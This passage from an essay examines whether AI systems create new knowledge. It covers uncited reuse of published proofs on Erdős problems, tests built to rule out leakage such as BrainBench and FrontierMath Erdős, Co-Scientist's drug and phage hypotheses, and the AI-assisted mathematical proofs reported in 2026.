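An AI system can also repeat a published argument from its training data without citing it. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". Logs of which papers an agent opened while it worked don't show what the model had absorbed in training.

Problem 397 is a good example of the difficulty. It concerns the numbers C(m) = (2m)!/(m!)², and asks whether there are only finitely many ways to make a product of some of them equal a product of others. Aletheia found a formula that gives infinitely many. Its first case is

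C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49).

Dividing both sides by C(49) confirms this. C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), so the left side is 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 5,544, and the right side is 6 × 924 = 5,544.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, working with the proof tool Aristotle, later found the same formula. Somebody then noticed that the problem was nearly identical to a question on China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person had complained in an online discussion of that test that the question was "too easy".

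Competition questions and their solutions are widely available online, so this one may well have been in both models' training data. But the formula may also be the natural way to solve the problem, so that two capable systems would probably find it independently. Aletheia's logs contain no sign that it looked up the solution, but they aren't enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

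The claim about problem 333 was more public. Early on Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that a 1977 paper by Erdős had already settled the problem, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports. Erdős and a co-author had published the question three years after the theorem that answers it.

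Aletheia had also gone through the 1977 argument for problem 333, but it cited the source in the last line of its answer. Without that citation, a known result would have looked like a new discovery. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully, and he later became a co-author of the DeepMind paper.

Feng and colleagues think subconscious plagiarism is very likely for problem 1089. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper that contains the answer, but it repeatedly mentioned that paper's sequel in its reasoning, and the sequel has almost the same authors and title.

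Specialists can be misled too. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes how Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof of half the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the full answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's half was exactly the same as his. The stronger GPT-5 Pro cited Alon's paper when asked the question in a new conversation. So after a model produces a proof, it is worth asking separately for earlier work.

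An AI's proof can be new even if the problem had already been solved. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 281, and people then found an earlier solution. Tao judged the two proofs "rather different". The AI's proof seems to have been new, and Feng and colleagues kept it on their list of novel AI results.

### AI-written research proposals

Outside mathematics, it is harder to decide whether two ideas are the same. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 researchers in natural language processing to look for copying in 50 AI-written documents: 36 new research proposals, four published examples from an earlier study by Si and colleagues, and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist. The researchers scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant that a significant part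 of the method combined two or three earlier papers without credit.

Gupta and Pruthi treated scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the supposed sources' authors to confirm the scores. After the replies, 12 documents (24%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. Another six had such a score, but the sources' authors did not reply. Including those six would raise the share to 36%.

One AI-written proposal used the same method as an earlier paper but replaced the term "weighted adjacency matrix" with "resonance graph". The proposal was a published example from a study by Si and colleagues, in which experts rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. The experts were judging how novel each idea seemed, without searching for a source.

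The main challenge to the 24% figure is that Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume the documents were plagiarised, which may have encouraged them to see copying. The source authors' replies suggest that it did, since they upheld only 12 of the 18 high scores they reviewed and lowered the other six to 3 or 2. If they had also upheld two-thirds of the six unanswered cases, the total would have been 16 documents, or 32%. The source authors may have been biased too, since people tend to recognise their own ideas in other people's work.

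The study also didn't compare AI proposals with human-written ones, so it can't show that AI copies more than people do. A close match doesn't prove copying, because the model may have reinvented the method, but in either case the proposal adds nothing new to the public record.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could do the search. They had the language model GPT-4o rewrite published papers as disguised proposals. When two models received both a proposal and its source, each detected the copying about 89% of the time. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine, the rates fell to 51% and 69%. The commercial detector Turnitin and the research tool OpenScholar caught none of the 36 proposals they received. The difficulty was therefore mostly in finding the earlier paper, as with the Erdős problems. But the models dated from 2024, and a year later GPT-5 was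 much better at finding obscure papers.

### What a failed search can show

After October 2025, Bloom, Tao and others began to note on the site when a language model had searched for a solution to a problem and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call such a note a "soft certificate" that the solution is probably not in the literature. It isn't proof, because a search can miss a published solution.

How strongly a failed search suggests that an answer is new depends on how many earlier solutions the search would normally catch. Feng and colleagues found earlier solutions for nine of their 13 answers. If their search caught 80% of those that existed, there were about eleven, so two of the four "new" answers are old as well. If it caught 90%, there were ten, so one is old. Nobody knows the true rate, and Feng and colleagues describe their count of new answers as an upper bound. They find it plausible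 that people had already discovered all the remaining solutions but never thought them worth publishing.

People rarely search this hard for earlier versions of human work. A referee may recognise a known result, but does not usually spend weeks looking for one. Feng and colleagues say that in their experience, human mathematicians very rarely duplicate published results. This is only their impression, but it is probably right, because mathematicians tend to know their own field and don't publish results that seem too easy. However, Guruswami and Gopalan had found their half of the answer without GPT-5, and Alon had already published that half too. To compare AI with people fairly, someone would have to run the same search on a sample of human papers.

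### Searching inside a new proof

These results are early. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the Erdős solutions of January 2026 as "low-hanging fruit", and later systems settled the unit distance problem in May and far more famous questions by November. Specialists would know if someone had already solved a famous problem, so there is little doubt that the answer is new. One then has to search the literature for the methods used in the proof, as Miller's complaint illustrates.

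In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for earlier versions of the ideas in some of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. The manuscripts form 372 groups, one for each problem or set of related problems, and Xie selected 38 groups on prominent problems. For each selected group, an AI system generally picked out up to three important devices in the proof, such as a lemma or a construction, and searched for earlier versions. It then graded each device as new, a new combination of known parts, incremental or unclear. One frequent pattern was an established theorem applied in a field where the search found no earlier use of it.

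Xie also found several constructions that closely resembled earlier work the manuscripts did not cite. In a few cases, OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning did name the source. One summary cited a pair of researchers six times, but the finished paper did not mention them. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore reveal a source that the paper omits. It is less certain that a device graded as new is actually new, because for some of the 38 groups the AI relied partly on what it already knew instead of running a fresh search.

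## Can a test rule out looking up the answer?

Researchers can set a test in which the system has nothing to look up, instead of searching the literature afterwards. They can ask about results published after a model's training ended, train a model only on text from before a known discovery, set open problems whose answers a computer can check, or ask for predictions about experiments that nobody has run or published. In each case, the answer or a strong hint of it can still get into the training data, the search results or the question itself. This is called leakage, and the tests prevent it much better for answers than for hints.

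### Neuroscience results from after the cut-off

A language model's training text ends on a certain date, called its cut-off. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues based a test, BrainBench, on this cut-off in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). BrainBench contains 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Experts made a second version of each abstract, changing the result but leaving the background and methods alone. For instance, if the original reported that blocking a receptor weakened a memory, the altered version might report that it strengthened the memory. The team calculated the probability each model assigned to the wording of each version, and counted the more probable version as the model's choice.

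The models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Guessing would give 50%, so the raw scores understate the gap. Someone who knew a share p of the answers and guessed the rest would score p + (1 − p)/2, which makes p about 63% for the models and 27% for the neuroscientists.

A paper from 2023 may have been online as a preprint in 2022, so the cut-off doesn't guarantee that it was absent from a model's training data. The team therefore looked for signs of memorised text. A memorised passage, such as the Gettysburg Address, is far more predictable to a model than the passage's general complexity would suggest, and the BrainBench abstracts showed no such pattern. This check can catch word-for-word recall, but it is less likely to catch a model that learned the same finding from a differently worded conference summary.

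The models' accuracy fell sharply when the input contained only the sentences with the results, so they must have been using the background and methods too, rather than only detecting that a sentence had been altered.

A test like this quickly goes out of date. A model trained in 2026 may well have had all 200 abstracts in its training data, so its score on them could not rule out recall. Testing that model requires newer papers.

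A model that passes has learned enough about a field to tell a likely outcome from an unlikely one, which could help a laboratory decide which experiments to run. But people had already chosen the question, designed the experiment and narrowed the answer to two options. A high score also partly reflects how predictable neuroscience is. The most valuable experiments often have surprising results, which a model trained on past papers is most likely to get wrong.

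### Models that stop in the past

Researchers can move the cut-off back so that they don't have to wait for new results. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues did this in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019). They used about 3.3 million abstracts to give each word an embedding, and looked for materials whose embeddings were close to that of "thermoelectric" (able to turn heat into electricity), although no abstract had described them that way. They then repeated the search using only abstracts from earlier years, and checked the predictions against later papers.

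The top 50 materials on each list were on average eight times as likely as randomly chosen unstudied materials to be studied as thermoelectrics within the following five years. One of them, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, entered the top five four years before anyone published a report of it as a good thermoelectric.

This is good evidence that old papers contain usable hints about later discoveries. But the test measures whether scientists studied a material, and they may have done so for the same fairly obvious reasons that put it on the list. Many materials that scientists study also turn out to be useless.

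Language models make a more ambitious version possible. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training one on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of historical text, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. They built the models for historical research, but the same method could test for discovery.

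Modern knowledge can leak into a model trained on old text in several ways. A scanned book may carry the wrong date or a modern preface. The model also has to learn to hold a conversation, and if a modern model writes the practice conversations, they can contain modern ideas. The people who write the questions know what Einstein found, so they may steer the model towards it without meaning to.

Even if a model's training data includes nothing published after the cut-off date, it can still contain part of the answer. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1911 he predicted that gravity bends light. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory that already described gravity through curved spacetime. A model that reached general relativity from the work available by then would have done something remarkable, but it would have started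 from Einstein's half-finished theory.

A failure would also be hard to interpret. Ranke-4B has four billion parameters, and current leading models train on trillions of tokens. Too little text from before 1913 may survive to train a model that is good at physics. If so, its failure would be weak evidence of what a modern model could do on a modern problem.

### Open problems with a proof checker

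Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because nobody can leak a proof that doesn't exist yet. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, which the research group Epoch AI launched in September 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, went through the 652 problems then open and picked those he considered the most interesting and difficult, which gave 68 conjectures, each written as a formal statement in Lean. To succeed, a system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

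Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, only mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program compared the submitted theorem with the original, in case the model had proved something easier, and replayed the whole proof through Lean's core. It also rejected proofs that redefined a term or assumed the result.

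At launch, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had settled two of the 68 conjectures, proving one for $247 and disproving the other for $218. OpenAI's older models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol settled none, nor did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Because the list of conjectures and the budget are fixed, the benchmark records failures as well as successes.

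Epoch AI also ran less systematic attempts with larger budgets, and across all of them GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68 problems. One of the three additional problems was problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 3, 5, 6 and 7. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 also have this property, but their largest member is bigger. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, however small the fraction, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

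The cheaper of its two disproofs cost $405, which is too much to count towards the official score. At $300 per attempt, with two successes in 68 attempts, each solution costs about $10,000. The wider set of attempts cost over $220,000 and produced five solutions, or about $44,000 per solution. That figure is higher partly because 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures all failed.

GPT-6 Astra settled problem 74 in all six attempts, apparently using three different arguments, and problem 126 in all four attempts, again using three. One would expect this variety if the model was working out the answers, and it is harder to explain if the model was reproducing a forgotten paper.

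Solutions will enter training data as people publish and discuss them, so Epoch AI plans to compare later models only on problems that were still unsolved at those models' training cut-offs. But the techniques needed for a proof may already be in the literature, and no cut-off can remove them. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by slightly adjusting existing methods. A pass therefore shows that the model produced a new result, which is at least the fourth step on the scale from retrieval to new concepts. Experts need time to decide whether the proof also contains a new idea, which would put it on the fifth.

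A fail is weaker evidence than a pass, because a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked.

The First Proof project avoids that difficulty by using ordinary written proofs. Mathematicians contributed problems they had already solved in their own research, and kept the solutions unpublished. In the first round, in February 2026, the agent Aletheia solved six out of ten, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). In the second, the organisers ran four AI systems, and at least one got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Failures are easier to interpret because every problem is known to be solvable. However,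 thirty referees had to read the 39 submissions, and people would have to repeat that work for each new system.

### Drugs that nobody had tried

In experimental science, the closest equivalent is to predict an experiment's result and then run the experiment. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, has gone through several such tests. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), Gottweis, Weng and colleagues asked it for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its top 30 suggestions, and three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

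But those three already had some evidence behind them. One, binimetinib, had been through a clinical trial in patients with this leukaemia, with limited success. The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. Three of the first five drugs had worked, compared with one of these three. That difference is far too small to prove anything, but it is in the direction we would expect if the earlier evidence had helped. According to Co-Scientist's output, others had already explored KIRA6's target in this leukaemia, so the new part was the choice of drug.

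The results for KIRA6 were also mixed. The table gives the concentration needed for half the maximum effect, so a lower number means more sensitive cells.

| Cell line | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (non-leukaemia control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity between KG-1a and the control cells, which is promising. However, two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control cells, so the drug would harm the control cells before it harmed those two lines.

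RAND suggested in 2025 that confirming a truly original prediction in the laboratory would show objectively that it was correct. It would, but a correct prediction is impressive only if most predictions of that kind fail. Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, and the leukaemia tests did not include a comparison with drugs chosen at random or by experts alone.

A test on liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, did compare Co-Scientist's drug choices with a researcher's. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two drugs, and neither worked in live human liver cells. Co-Scientist chose three, and two worked. But if two of the five drugs work, there is a 3 in 10 chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three even if it were no better at choosing than Peltz.

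Other teams have reported similar success rates. *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* describes laboratory tests of drug combinations that a language model proposed for breast cancer. According to the review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, the model was GPT-4, and 3 of its 12 combinations showed more synergy (a greater combined effect than the drugs' separate effects would suggest) than combinations known to be effective. In a second round, 3 of 4 suggestions showed some synergy. The second round seems to use an easier standard, so the two success rates, 25% and 75%, aren't directly comparable.

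Even so, a prediction that passes this kind of test adds to the public record, because the experiment that checks it also produces new knowledge.

### Borrowed tails

The best-known test of Co-Scientist used an experiment that scientists had already done but not published. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a capsid, the protein shell that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Some bacteria carry short stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), which build their own capsids but must take their tails from phages. PICIs can spread genes for antibiotic resistance.

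A phage's tail usually fits only one species of bacterium, or even one strain. Yet Penadés's group found almost identical cf-PICIs in different species, including one in seven species from five genera. The group eventually worked out how cf-PICIs spread between species and published the answer in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025). Capsids without tails escape from the cell and attach to loose tails from phages that infect other species. The tail then determines which bacteria receive the DNA.

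Before that paper came out, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five hypotheses. The top one was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to widen their host range. He was so surprised that he wrote to Google to check that nobody had got into his computer.

The answer was not in print. The group had held back its results because of a pending patent, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). Accounts differ on how much information the system had. Gottweis and colleagues describe it as "minimal background information". Horizons reports that the models received the research question, the scientists' introduction and their list of references. Imperial College London's *'Microbial piracy' uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* adds that the AI also used web searches, papers and databases.

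An introduction and a reference list can reveal a lot about the answer, because people who already know it write the introduction to explain why it matters and choose references that bear on it. The question also helped the system by establishing that cf-PICIs spread between species and that there was a mechanism to find.

Critics soon pointed to a paper the group had published in January 2023, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues), which was among the material the system had. The cf-PICI still spread when the group disabled a helper phage's capsid genes, but not when they disabled the phage's tail genes. They also found related cf-PICIs in very distantly related bacteria, and suggested that these elements either had an exceptionally broad range of hosts or were very old and had diversified along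 with the bacteria.

So most of the argument was already available. A cf-PICI needs only a tail from a phage, the tail determines the host, and related cf-PICIs live in very different hosts. Together, these premises suggest that cf-PICIs use tails from different phages. The argument has much the same form as Swanson's about fish oil, except that one paper supplied two of the premises.

The 2023 paper did not draw that conclusion because the researchers then thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, according to Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a repost of a New Scientist article. They later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The article suggests that Co-Scientist may have got the right answer because it missed this apparent restriction. If so, it was partly lucky, though ignoring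 an untested assumption is also a legitimate way to make discoveries. The surprising part of the laboratory's discovery was where the capsid meets the tail, and the hypothesis as Gottweis and colleagues summarise it doesn't specify this.

Penadés accepted much of the criticism. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he said, and he credited the system with putting the pieces together. He also said that his team had tried other AI systems and none had found the answer, some even when given the paper that described it. This is some evidence that the background material didn't simply give the answer away, because the other systems should then have found it too. The evidence would be stronger with a count of each system's attempts.

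He also said that the other four hypotheses made sense, according to a quote in an online discussion titled *sparks of original thought*. One of them, he said, was an idea his group had never considered and had started to work on. If that hypothesis holds up, it will be better evidence than the famous one, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed it.

The top hypothesis belongs on the third step of the scale, which is joining published findings. No paper stated it, so it was more than retrieval, and it was new to the public record because the laboratory's version was still private. But it was only a hypothesis, and the experiments by He and colleagues established that it was true.

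For the same reason, the popular comparison between two days and a decade is misleading. The decade included the experiments and the work behind the 2023 paper, which the system received as a starting point. A fair comparison would use the time a good microbiologist would take to reach the same hypothesis after reading the same material, which nobody has measured.

Unpublished results make a convenient test because the answer is already there to compare with the AI's hypothesis. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, point out that validating a hypothesis could otherwise take decades. But their test covered a single case, and the discoverers and the company that built the system judged the match themselves. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, called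 Google's study "more of a showcase paper". Testing a system like this on a few hundred unpublished results from many laboratories, and reporting every miss, would show how often it is right.

### Who chose the question?

In all these tests, a person chose the question. Penadés had picked a puzzle worth years of work before Co-Scientist received it, and Bloom had picked the 68 conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their benchmark measures only the ability to solve problems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it.

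Importance is easier to build into a test. Bloom chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it, so he judged their importance before anyone knew the answers. The selection still reflects one mathematician's taste, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which every pair has a different sum), a favourite subject of his. In biology, researchers usually can't judge a result's importance reliably until other laboratories have tried to use it.

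To test whether an AI can choose good questions, researchers would have to let it choose some, pursue them alongside questions that people chose, and wait several years to see which produced useful results.

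## What do solved open problems in mathematics show?

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence on whether AI creates knowledge. Mathematicians recorded the famous open problems long before any AI could solve them, so a correct solution to one is almost certainly new, and checking it doesn't require a laboratory.

Solutions to some open problems are especially easy to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a list of open problems that each come with a program for testing any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody knew of one when the list came out, but a computer can check a proposed matrix almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

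### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs. In a large square grid with spacing 1, almost every point has four neighbours at distance 1, and each pair belongs to two points, so there are about 2n pairs.

Choosing a different unit gives more pairs. On the same grid, a typical point has 12 others at distance 5, because you can go 5 steps along a row or column, or 3 steps one way and 4 the other (3² + 4² = 5²). Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns that distance into 1, and the number of pairs at distance 1 rises to about 6n. The distance √1105 gives 32 neighbours and about 16n pairs, because 1105 is the sum of two squares in four ways, such as 33² + 4². Erdős showed that the multiplier (2, 6, 16 and so on) can grow without limit as n grows, though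 more slowly than any fixed power of n. He conjectured that no arrangement of points could do fundamentally better.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements in which the multiplier grows as fast as a fixed power of n. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Quanta Magazine called the counterexample the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model.

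The new idea came from algebraic number theory. Sums of two squares are closely connected to factorisation in a larger number system. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² corresponds to 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), where i is the square root of −1. Numbers such as 2 + i belong to the simplest of the extended number systems that algebraic number theorists study. Elementary number theory was therefore part of the problem from the start, but nobody had managed to apply the deeper theory to it until the model did so and found point sets that no square grid can match.

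OpenAI published a companion paper in which nine mathematicians discussed and streamlined the proof. Gowers wrote there that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, "without any hesitation". Within weeks, people had improved substantially on the model's result.

Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques on another of Erdős's conjectures, which is about how many different sums and how many different products you can make from pairs of numbers in a set. If a number can be paired with itself, the set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős conjectured that for large sets, at least one of the two counts must be close to the square of the set's size. The mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than that,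 but they left the version for whole numbers open.

The AI's result was new and correct, and people understood it well enough to build on it almost immediately, which makes it a very clear case of AI creating knowledge.

### 372 problems in one day

In September OpenAI announced that a model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer went through the release in *On mass-produced math* (2026). By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%.

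Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI had not shared how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. He was right that a serious assessment needs both. Leech and colleagues estimate that about 4,000 problems were posed, which gives a success rate of 9.3% per attempt, or 5.9% for full solutions. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%.

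| 2026 | Problems tried | New results |
|---|---|---|
| January | 700 Erdős problems (Google DeepMind) | 4 (0.6%) |
| May | 353 Erdős problems already stated in formal logic (Google DeepMind) | 9 (2.5%) |
| October | About 4,000 major open problems (OpenAI) | 372 (9.3%), about 234 of them full solutions (5.9%) |

The problems differ too much for a direct comparison, but the October problems were generally much more important than the typical Erdős problem, so the table probably understates the improvement. Outsiders had also expected less. In August, a commenter on Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1 to 5% of the conjectures it had tried.

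The October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same and are included, each full solution cost about 17 times as much, or $1,700 to $17,000. A mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem usually takes would be far higher.

About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. The certificates leave little doubt about the logic, but nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

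### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the October papers concerned the Riemann zeta function, a formula that encodes how the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at complex numbers with real part between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that these zeros all have real part 1/2. The further their real parts are from 1/2, the more irregular the primes can be.

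Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so by symmetry there are none in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. This limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x to the power 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the error can be at most around 10²¹. Under the full hypothesis, the limit would be around 10¹². The theorem's formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the zeta function in Lean's library, so the model is unlikely to have proved something easier by mistake.

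The full hypothesis was proved six weeks later. On 19 November, someone at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he answered that one couldn't be sure anymore. The next morning he learned that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, had proved it with Anthropic's models. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the result covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

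Three days later, Anthropic proved another central conjecture, and OpenAI proved it later the same day. It concerns the determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, these are ad − bc and ad + bc, and larger tables have similar formulas with many more terms. The determinant can be computed with a short sequence of additions and multiplications, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent cannot. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that both proofs show the number of steps needed for the permanent grows faster than any power of the table's size, but that they give different minimums. Two companies proving the same theorem on one day suggests that neither result was luck, although both may have built on the same recent work.

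### A third of the most discussed problems

Companies can choose which of their own successes to stress, so an independent list of important problems is a better guide to the pace of progress. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked when each was resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

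Since 34 years contain 68 half-years, the recent rate is more than 68 times the earlier average. The ranking may miss some older successes, because a problem solved in 1995 had less time to be mentioned as an open question. But this bias could hardly explain so large a difference.

Leech and colleagues used another ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), and found that the October release included claimed solutions to 90 of the 500. Language models produced the ranking by comparing problems two at a time and judging which was more important. Its makers describe it as a model-based assessment, not an expert consensus. Counts of mentions are cruder, but they mostly reflect what mathematicians were writing about before AI could solve any of these problems.

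In both analyses, counterexamples are a minority of the AI results, though people sometimes suspect that AI is mainly good at finding them because a machine might stumble on one by trying many cases. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 among the 372 October results, or 21%.

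### Does AI only recombine known methods?

An AI's proof can contain something that is not in the literature, so in this sense language models do more than recombine what they have read. The October paper on the zeta function, for instance, proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes by filtering out the others.

A stronger example may be the proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, also from October. The conjecture is, in effect, that certain problems are hard even to solve approximately. One such problem is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more (assuming P ≠ NP, the standard belief that some problems have no fast solution).

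Proofs in this area usually depend on a code, a way of writing down a proposed solution with so much redundancy that a few spot checks will expose a mistake. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, looked at the AI's proof on the night of its release. In messages that her husband published in *Shtetl-Optimized* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" unlike either of the usual ones. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI to help her read it, and thought that a more natural proof might exist. First impressions of an almost unreadable paper are weak evidence, but few people were better placed to judge whether the code was new.

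The claim that AI proofs mostly consist of known methods is much more plausible. According to the zeta paper, its main contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison work together, and one verdict on its originality, quoted by Leech and colleagues, was "nothing much". Yet known methods can evidently be combined to produce something that experts did not think possible. Leech and colleagues also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without proving the full hypothesis.

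Roman Sauer similarly told Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI's solutions to two of the problems used one of his favourite tricks and his recent work with it. The trick is to replace a curved space, called a manifold, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He said the two problems "could not be farther apart" and called the solutions "deeply creative".

Sauer also repeated the old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. Most human proofs would therefore fail a strict standard of novelty too. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a link to elliptic curves that others had suggested and established, although Wiles had to add an important new technique to finish it. Ordinary papers contain much less that is new. On the scale from retrieval to new concepts, most human theorems are new results by known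 methods, and most of the October results probably are too.

Nobody knows whether AI proofs contain fewer new techniques than human proofs of equally hard problems. Finding out would require searching prior work in the same way for both sets of proofs.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) criticizes people who dismiss each thing AI has just done and promise to be impressed by the next. His criticism is fair to anyone who said in 2025 that solving a famous open problem would prove originality and now says that it doesn't. But it still matters which proofs contain new methods, because other people can use those methods on other problems.

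### Solutions and understanding

Reusable methods are much of what the 25 Fields medallists wanted to protect in their declaration of 11 September, which had more than 7,200 signatures within five days. They called famous problems "landmarks and lighthouses". Solving a problem that had resisted everyone usually took a new insight, so a solution was a reliable sign of one. Mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the proof until it could go into a textbook. In Tao's post, the medallists complain that AI companies skip this process, announcing solutions in a rush that leaves no time to isolate the new ideas or credit the earlier work behind them.

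The results of 2026 include examples for both sides. People built on the 18-page unit distance proof within weeks. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to more than 250,000 pages, and he had not published a written paper when he announced it, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called it unreadable to humans. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, so every theorem that assumed it is now established. They don't yet know why it is true, which is much of what they hoped to learn from a proof.

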